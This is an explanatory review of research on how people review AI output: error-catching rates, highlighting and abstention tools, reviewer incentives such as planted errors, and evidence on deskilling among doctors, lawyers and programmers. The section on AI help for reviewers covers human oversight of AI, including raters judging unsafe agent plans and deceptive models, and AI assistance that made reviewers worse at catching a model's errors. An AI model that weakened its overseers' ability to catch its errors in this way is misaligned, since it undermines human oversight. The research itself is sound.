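Domain expertise matters most for the checks that take the most work. Anyone can find out that a cited case doesn't exist, but it takes a lawyer to see that a real one has been misread. In law, the opposing side also has a reason to look for the mistake. Consulting usually has no opposing side, and the client often hired the consultants because it lacked the expertise itself. If the advice is bad, the client may find out years later or never, because it can't see what would have happened with different advice.

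Errors are hardest to verify in medicine, because a patient can recover after the wrong treatment or get worse after the right one. So a doctor who overrules an AI may never learn which of them was right. Even in the Kenyan study, with almost 10,000 patients and two weeks of follow-up, the researchers could not tell whether the AI had slightly reduced treatment failures or made no difference.

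## Which procedures, incentives and tools make review work better

Changing how people review AI output can raise the share of errors they catch. In the experiments below, the largest gain came from marking likely mistakes and omissions in the draft. Several other remedies mainly change how often reviewers agree with the AI, which improves the output only if reviewers also get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

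### Marking doubtful passages

Marks in a draft can show reviewers which sentences are wrong and what is missing. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes a field experiment that the consulting firm Accenture ran with MIT. The participants, 140 of Accenture's research staff, had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles, and could use as much or as little of a text by ChatGPT as they liked.

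MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes three versions of that text. The first had no marks. The second highlighted likely errors in orange and listed details that ChatGPT had left out from the prompt in blue below the text. The third also highlighted terms that matched the prompt or known sources in purple.

| | No marks | Errors and omissions marked | Matching text marked too |
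|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first and second summary | – | Not significant | 43% and 61% |

People without marks also missed 31% more errors than the other groups in the first summary and 10% more in the second. Marking tripled the detection of omissions but helped much less with errors. Even with the omissions listed below the text, people detected only about half of them, though they may have thought some too minor to mention. The purple highlighting took up time without helping people detect omissions.

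The marks were probably better than a real product could supply, because the tool was hypothetical and the researchers produced its marks with a mixture of software and human judgement. Somebody had therefore already done part of the review, and an employer would have to pay for that work. Accenture also has an interest in the result, since it advises companies on AI and Chakraborty is its chief responsible AI officer.

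Afterwards, the three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Renée Gosline takes this as a sign of overconfidence. It could equally mean that the marks helped people while they could see them, but that people learned little from them.

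Many tools would instead mark the passages where the model's uncertainty is high. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. The model answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw none of these.

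None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and scoring the steps made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Some people apparently relied on the scores instead of checking.

The result may differ from Accenture's because the marks meant different things. Orange marked passages that had failed a comparison with outside information, whereas red marked words that the model had been less likely to write. A model can give a false claim high confidence. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual claims, reports the lowest uncertainty for false claims that a model repeats every time it answers. Readers may also assume that somebody has checked the unmarked text. Marks based on sources are therefore a better choice than marks based on the model's confidence, at least where sources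 exist.

### Forming a view first

People who see an AI's answer first tend to stay close to it, so a common proposal is to have them think about the problem before they look. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested the timing of AI use with 393 people recruited online. Participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision, in 10 or 30 minutes.

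The researchers randomly varied when people could use GPT-4o. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for invented information, repetition and writing errors.

| Access to GPT-4o | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
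| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the AI from the start did significantly better than those who got it late when they had ten minutes, but slightly worse when they had 30. This reversal is statistically well supported, but none of the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes was significant, so the one-point advantage of working alone first is uncertain.

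When given 30 minutes, people who got the AI late also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Some who had argued only against the offer used the AI to find points in its favour. People who had the AI throughout correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people without it, and remembered less of what they had read.

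The experiment measured the quality of essays, not the number of errors participants caught. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their own testing where GPT-4o misrepresented a document, so participants probably had few errors to catch. The results for memory and source evaluation are still relevant because someone who knows the documents is better able to notice when a draft misstates them.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's output takes time, and a manager who asks for this but allows only ten minutes may get neither a sound independent view nor a careful review. It can also make people stick to their own mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored slightly higher when the AI gave its answer first than when they gave theirs first.

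A simpler method is to ask reviewers a question before they accept a draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such questions in AI-assisted writing, with errors planted in three of five tasks. People asked about the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those asked "what if" questions missed the most. The assumptions group also raised the fewest doubts about correct work.

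Only the difference in missed errors between those two groups was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing. It does suggest that the wording of the question matters. Readers go back to the draft to answer a question about assumptions, whereas a hypothetical may lead them away from it.

### Letting the AI abstain

An AI can abstain from answering some questions, ideally those it would probably get wrong. Suppose it would get ten of 100 questions wrong, and it abstains on 20 that include six of those ten. Only four of its remaining 80 answers are wrong, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. But somebody must then answer the other 20 questions without its help.

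Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, examined how people respond to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions. For each one, they chose an option, usually saw advice generated with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and could then change their choice. For a randomly selected group, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

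| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference in response between self-rated experts and everyone else was statistically significant, although the fall among everyone else could be due to chance. The experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but this statistically explained only about two points of the 15-point increase. Experts whose first choice was wrong seemed to tire of constant advice, and their acceptance of it fell from 57% to 41% over the session. Acceptance did not fall when the AI sometimes abstained, but these figures come from a small number of decisions.

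The study doesn't show that abstention helps people catch errors. The advice was always right and the abstentions were random, so accepting more advice couldn't do harm. With a less accurate AI, the same experts might have accepted more errors. Wolczynski and colleagues offer a possible remedy for a different problem, which is that experts sometimes ignore good advice, as many of the Kenyan clinical officers did. Holding back comments that add little might make clinicians more willing to read the rest.

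### Training people to check AI

Employers and educators propose training more often than any other remedy, but few studies of it measure how many errors people catch. The trials of the Bocconi reasoning lesson and of Anand and Idan's study roadmap did not measure this, and there is no sign that prompting guidance protected the consultants who used GPT-4.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments that also differ in what they measured. In one, people received descriptions of an AI's typical failures, and the researchers measured how many errors they detected. In another, people received training in prompting, and the researchers measured the quality of the work. An employer can't tell from the quality of the work whether staff have become better at checking.

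*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) is about teaching users, before they start work, where a particular model tends to fail. It proposes judging the lesson by whether people can then predict the model's errors, rather than by the accuracy of people and AI together. This is a sensible test of whether they learned the lesson, but better prediction doesn't guarantee that they will catch more errors. A person may correctly predict that a model will get a tax question wrong and still not know the answer. The lesson may also go out of date when the supplier replaces the model.

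A firm could run a better test itself by training a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, giving all of them the same drafts with known errors, and counting both the errors they fix and the correct passages they make worse. If it counted only the fixes, a course that merely made reviewers more suspicious would look like a success.

### Paying for vigilance

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025), of the Wharton School, have modelled why reviewers may stop checking even when they know how. A firm usually can't see how carefully a reviewer reads. As an AI makes fewer errors, careful reading finds fewer of them, so the firm has to offer reviewers more to make careful reading worthwhile.

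Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer £5 worth of time and effort and always finds the error if there is one, while skimming finds nothing. The firm pays a bonus *b* for each error found. If the AI's error rate is *e*, a careful check earns *eb* on average, so a careful check is worthwhile for the reviewer only if *b* is at least £5/*e*.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per error found | Average cost per draft, paying for errors found | Cost per draft, paying for correct drafts |
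|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £25 | £5 | £25 |
| 5% | £100 | £5 | £100 |
| 1% | £500 | £5 | £500 |
| 0.1% | £5,000 | £5 | £5,000 |

The last column shows what happens if the firm can judge only whether the finished draft is correct. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who skims collects the payment on 99 drafts in 100. Careful checking earns one more payment, so each payment must be large enough to cover the effort of checking all 100. The firm therefore pays £500 for almost every draft, even though the AI got most of them right.

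At a 1% error rate, a £500 bonus for each error found keeps the average cost at £5 a draft, but somebody has to confirm each error. Someone who reviews 20 drafts a week would wait five weeks, on average, for a bonus and would be tempted to report doubtful errors in the meantime, which could raise the wrong-correction rate. The firm still pays £500 for each error found, so checking at this error rate is worth paying for only if a missed error would do more than £500 of damage.

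In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, any scheme that rewards only the correctness of finished work, whether simple or complicated, needs payments that grow without limit as AI errors become rarer. A complicated scheme may slow the growth.

They propose planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues also suggest. If the firm plants an error in 5% of drafts and pays £100 for each one corrected, a careful check earns £5 on average however accurate the AI is. Reviewers who can't tell which drafts contain planted errors have to check them all. The firm can create the errors by altering good drafts, or it can reuse real mistakes. It must make the planted errors realistic and remove any that reviewers miss, which would be essential in a hospital.

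These are mathematical results about people who know the AI's error rate and weigh only pay against effort. Real reviewers may also care about their patients or their reputation. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that professional norms alone are not enough, but this is an untested assumption in its model. Payment with feedback did help in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but their AI was wrong so often that even a small reward made checking worthwhile.

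Bastani and Cachon's model also differs from Qi and Wang's, in which workers make too little effort because they overrate the AI. Bastani and Cachon's reviewers judge the AI correctly and skim anyway, so telling them its true error rate would not help. Wharton notes that a firm might then rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. A similar model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* predicts that people can do worse with a better algorithm because they are less engaged.

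### AI help for reviewers

An AI can help people check answers by suggesting alternatives or breaking a hard question into parts. Shi and colleagues tested both methods on their questions about AI oversight in July and August 2026, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive.

Panels of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Accuracy would have been 78.0% if the right answer had been chosen whenever either the panel or Sonnet had it. People were useful partly because they made different mistakes from the model. On questions held back for testing, choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini in the same way would have given 74.9%, less than pairing either model with people.

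Raters in other groups had AI help. In one method, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those on which it had high confidence, and left the rest to the rater.

| Panel accuracy | List of answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
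| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |

In 1,000 such questions, Sonnet would get about 347 wrong. Unaided panels would have the right answer to about 127 of those, and panels with the list to only about 71. The panels' overall accuracy barely changed, so an organisation that tracked only that figure would not notice that its reviewers had become much less useful for correcting Sonnet's errors.

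Raters rarely chose the correct alternatives on the list. On two of the eight sets of questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. The other method was meant for people to fill gaps in the AI's knowledge, but on questions about culture Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers. Panels judged unsafe plans well without help, but even there they became less accurate with either kind of help.

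Automatically choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly by how confident each was, did not help on average either, even with the best rule for each of 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and raters. The models' confidence was only a moderate guide to whether their answers were right. Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

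The researchers did not randomise these comparisons. They recruited raters separately for each method, so the groups may have differed, and each method used a different model. They also chose sets of questions on which a test model scored below 70%, so errors were far more common than in most offices. The raters were not professionals, and an expert might hold on to a correct view more firmly. Unaided panels answered without seeing the AI's answer, so the 36.7% figure does not measure how often reviewers catch AI errors.

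Reviewers' accuracy seems to depend on what the AI shows them. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues gave some raters the evidence an AI had gathered but not its verdict. On claims where the AI was unsure, this raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the evidence, which was not a significant difference. Other kinds of help that did more good when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong.

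This seems to conflict with Chanda and colleagues' finding that citations made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice. But those doctors saw the citation beneath a stated answer, which they could accept without weighing the source. Hiding the answer makes reviewers reach their own conclusion, so it probably saves less time than showing it. For important claims, hiding the answer is still the most promising form of AI help in these studies.

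### Selective review

Selective review assigns skilled staff to the cases where errors are likely, serious and possible to check. A reviewer who makes a fairly accurate AI's output worse overall can still improve the riskiest part of it, where the error rate is high enough that the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and a firm can identify 200 risky drafts that include 30 of those 50. A quick review again catches 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct drafts. The last row of the table assumes that spending more time on each risky draft raises the catch rate to 80%. All the figures are illustrative.

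| | Errors put right | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Quick review of all 1,000 | 20 | about 48 | about 78 |
| Quick review of the risky 200 | 12 | about 9 | about 47 |
| Careful review of the risky 200 | 24 | about 9 | about 35 |

Selecting risky drafts for review also lowers the bonus needed to keep reviewers vigilant. In the risky group 15% of drafts are wrong, so the bonus needed for each error found would fall from £100 to about £33. Wharton makes the same point when it recommends AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses over AI that fails rarely and at random.

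The size of the possible harm matters too. If an undetected error costs *H*, an error that the reviewer introduces costs *h*, and the reviewer's time costs *t*, review is worthwhile when

*ecH* > (1 − *e*)*wh* + *t*.

Somebody should check every drug dose, even though wrong doses are rare, because *H* is large and comparing the dose with the prescription is quick and reliable. Clumsy sentences in internal memos may be much more common and still not be worth a specialist's time.

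Reasonable evidence suggests that firms can find cases where AI errors are likely. Xu and colleagues, who compared human and AI judgement across diverse tasks, examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them (62%), about twice its error rate across the study. Showing people the AI's two leading answers to these questions helped significantly only where the AI was right, so finding doubtful cases is easier than getting people to answer them correctly.

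In office work, some AI outputs can also need human review more than others. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) examined about 7,000 AI checks of individual entries in 200 applications. On average, 76% needed no human intervention, because the AI's result was either correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit. Reviewing only the other 24% could save much of the reviewing time, but the study doesn't show that a firm could identify those checks in advance, since somebody had to evaluate the results to sort them.

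Identifying serious errors is often simpler, because it depends on how people will use the output. Accenture asks everyone who starts an AI project four questions about risk and gives higher-risk projects extra oversight, according to Stackpole. A short questionnaire can't locate the errors, but it can keep experts from spending hours on low-risk output such as a newsletter.

The firm also has to choose who reviews the selected cases. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model by Zhong in which the best order of checkers depends on each checker's chance of correcting an error divided by their chance of introducing one (*c*/*w*). The checker with the highest ratio should go last. A senior person who catches many errors but rewrites everything may belong earlier in the chain than a colleague who catches fewer but leaves correct work alone.

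Someone also has to be available to review the hard cases. In their model of the firm, Xu and colleagues find that demand for senior experts can hold steady or rise while AI is still improving, because people pass difficult problems up to them. A company that cuts its senior staff as soon as AI can do the routine work may have nobody free to review the cases its system selects for review.

The main weakness of selecting drafts by confidence is that it misses confident errors, which *SpanUQ* scores as least uncertain. A firm can limit this risk by also checking a random sample of the drafts it didn't select. In the example above, the 800 unselected drafts contain 20 errors, so a careful check of 100 of those drafts would find two or three errors on average. If the firm found ten, it would know that its selection method was failing.

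## Whether relying on AI wears down the skills that review needs

People who let AI do a task for them often learn less from the task, but the evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already have is weak. In the most relevant trial with working professionals, three months of using AI seems to have made senior lawyers better at reviewing drafts without it.

Relying on AI may weaken people's ability to review its work, because people learn to judge work largely by doing it, and AI now does much of it. An article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argues that today's expert lawyers, radiologists and economists developed their judgement by working through cases unaided and learning from their mistakes. A manager can't tell from a junior analyst's memo whether the analyst learned this way. In Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a reply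 to the MIT economist David Autor warns that professions that lose their routine work may eventually run short of people with senior judgement.

Relying on AI could weaken reviewers' skills in three ways. People may make less effort while they use it, they may lose a skill they once had, or newcomers may never learn the skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, reports that some medical researchers call the third "never-skilling". An employer may be able to restore effort with time or incentives, and a lost skill through practice. Someone who never learned the skill has to start from the beginning, and may need a teacher who still has it.

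### Less effort

Much of the evidence about effort is self-reported, as in Lee and colleagues' survey of office workers. Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools had lower critical thinking scores, and the data were consistent with their leaving more of their thinking to AI. But Riva and colleagues note that the scores were self-reported, the survey covered a single point in time, and the article later needed a correction. The survey can't show whether AI weakened people's thinking or whether people who think less critically use AI more.

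*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who have used AI make less effort after they stop using it. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. They randomly assigned participants to work through a series of problems either alone or with help from GPT-5, a 2025 model that already had the answers. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem.

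| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Experiment 1 probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve those problems by copying its answers. The exclusions removed only six of the 191 people with AI, compared with 43 of the 163 without it, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. Experiment 2 tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap was six points, down from 17 in Experiment 1. The difference in skipping in Experiment 2 could be due to chance.

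The people who worked alone had just practised 11 similar problems, so some of the remaining gap may reflect that extra practice rather than harm from AI. How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In Experiment 2, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in motivation. A logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), had a similar result. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

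A reviewer who gives up on a difficult paragraph will probably leave its errors in place. But Liu and colleagues' participants could skip questions without losing pay. The researchers also tested them immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

### Skills that people already have

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen and generates no text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without AI in the three months after.

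The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a relative fall of about 21%. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but the study was observational, and differences in the patients or the season could also explain it. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing a skill after using AI.

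A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
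|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors disappeared after adjustment for differences such as patients' ages. Three of those seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

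The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The uncertainty in the Norwegian result allows for a fall of roughly five points among the experienced doctors, close to the Polish figure. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish centres had made it part of routine practice, and doctors who expect its help with the next patient might become less watchful when examining one without it. A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better when working without it, but it covered only six doctors.

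### Skills that newcomers need to learn

The experiment most relevant to the skills reviewers need comes from researchers working with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

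The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI users finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (working out why code goes wrong), which is the tested skill closest to review. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them alone, which probably helped them learn.

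Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who pasted in its code scored 39% on average. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65% and took less than three minutes longer than the first group. Two who had the AI write the code and then explain it scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Though new to Trio, more than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience.

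In a larger trial, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied 573 consultants who attempted data science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT and training in its use scored higher than the others, but afterwards they showed no sign of being better at answering technical questions without it. A manager who judged them by their finished work would therefore overestimate how well they could check the next analysis, though the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT stopped them from learning.

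### AI as a teacher

The same kind of model can also help people learn. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised grades in mathematics practice by 48%, but the students who had it then scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. In another trial, 194 physics students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class, and in less time. *Coach not crutch* (2025) reports that people who practised writing with AI wrote better on their own a day later, despite making less effort in practice.

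*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota. One group used AI, which Midwest Frontier AI identifies as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a memo summarising the law on a topic. Then, without AI, both groups took a closed-book test and applied the law to a client's problem. The researchers had predicted that the AI group would understand the law less well, but it did no worse on the test and wrote better advice.

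Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* suggests that the better first memo gave students a stronger foundation. The result may differ from Shen and Tamkin's because the law students used AI to prepare and then practised the harder step themselves, while some of the programmers had AI do what they were supposed to learn. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the law study's researchers, still cautions in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students need core legal skills before they rely on AI.

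Reviewers may be able to lose some skills safely, but only if they can still find errors without them. For example, a developer who forgets how to write a loop from memory may still notice that a shop's code accepts a discount of 120%. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. But Choudhuri also argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

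Having access to AI also doesn't necessarily stop people from using what they know. The Bocconi students who had learned causal reasoning still used it when they had ChatGPT.

### Lawyers after three months

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms and gave a randomly chosen group an AI drafting assistant to test how it affected both their work and their skills. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that the assistant raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90. After 90 days, the lawyers also redlined (marked corrections on) a patent draft without AI, a task much closer to human review than a programming quiz is.

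Senior lawyers who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on the redlining than seniors who hadn't, which would put the average AI user ahead of about two-thirds of the non-users. Junior lawyers, with less than seven years' experience, showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors who had used AI had more high scores and more low ones.

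An experienced lawyer who notices a weak claim in an AI draft is practising review, while a junior may learn from the draft or just accept it. This would explain the results, though the trial didn't test it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split among 10,419 competitive programmers. Practice habits that resembled AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among programmers connected with elite contest teams.

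The results for juniors are very uncertain. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial, and *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that just 24 juniors did the redlining, seven of them in the group without AI. Google paid for the trial and supplied the assistant. Autor, a visiting fellow at Google, nevertheless told Fortune that "Young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

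Other workplace evidence is also more encouraging than the laboratory studies. Riva and colleagues cite research on 5,172 customer-support agents, who kept part of their productivity gain when their AI assistant was out of service. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, which drew on the work of the best agents.

Three months is still a short time in a career, and most of the research that Riva and colleagues review covers only minutes to weeks. Companies' records of AI use can't make up for the lack of longer studies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records mostly show people using skills they already have, not whether the next generation is acquiring them. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

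### What lost skill would do to review

No study seems to have measured reviewers' catch rate before and after years of using AI, but the break-even formula can illustrate how a drop in that rate could affect the output. Suppose an AI makes errors in 120 of 1,000 drafts, and reviewers catch 40% of errors and spoil 5% of correct drafts. They fix 48 drafts and spoil 44, so review helps slightly. If their catch rate fell by a fifth, to 32%, they would fix only about 38 and still spoil 44, leaving about 126 faulty drafts, more than the AI produced. If less skilled reviewers also challenged the AI less often, they would spoil fewer correct drafts, which would offset some of the loss.

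The fall could be steeper if losing a skill affects more than one of the five steps in catching an error. If the success rates for noticing a discrepancy and working out which version is right each fell from 90% to 70%, and the other three steps stayed at 90%, the share of errors caught would drop from 59% to about 36%.

When newcomers fail to learn, review gets worse slowly. Suppose a firm has 100 reviewers who catch 60% of errors, and each year it replaces five who retire with people who catch 40%. The average catch rate falls by one percentage point a year, which nobody is likely to notice, and reaches 50% after ten years. By then the firm would also have fewer experts to train new recruits. Each firm has some reason to let others pay for the training, because it can hire experienced reviewers from elsewhere, but that stops working if every firm does it.

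Riva and colleagues propose, as ideas to test, that employers regularly measure what staff can do without AI and have people who are still learning attempt a task before using AI. Rules against using AI may be hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings.
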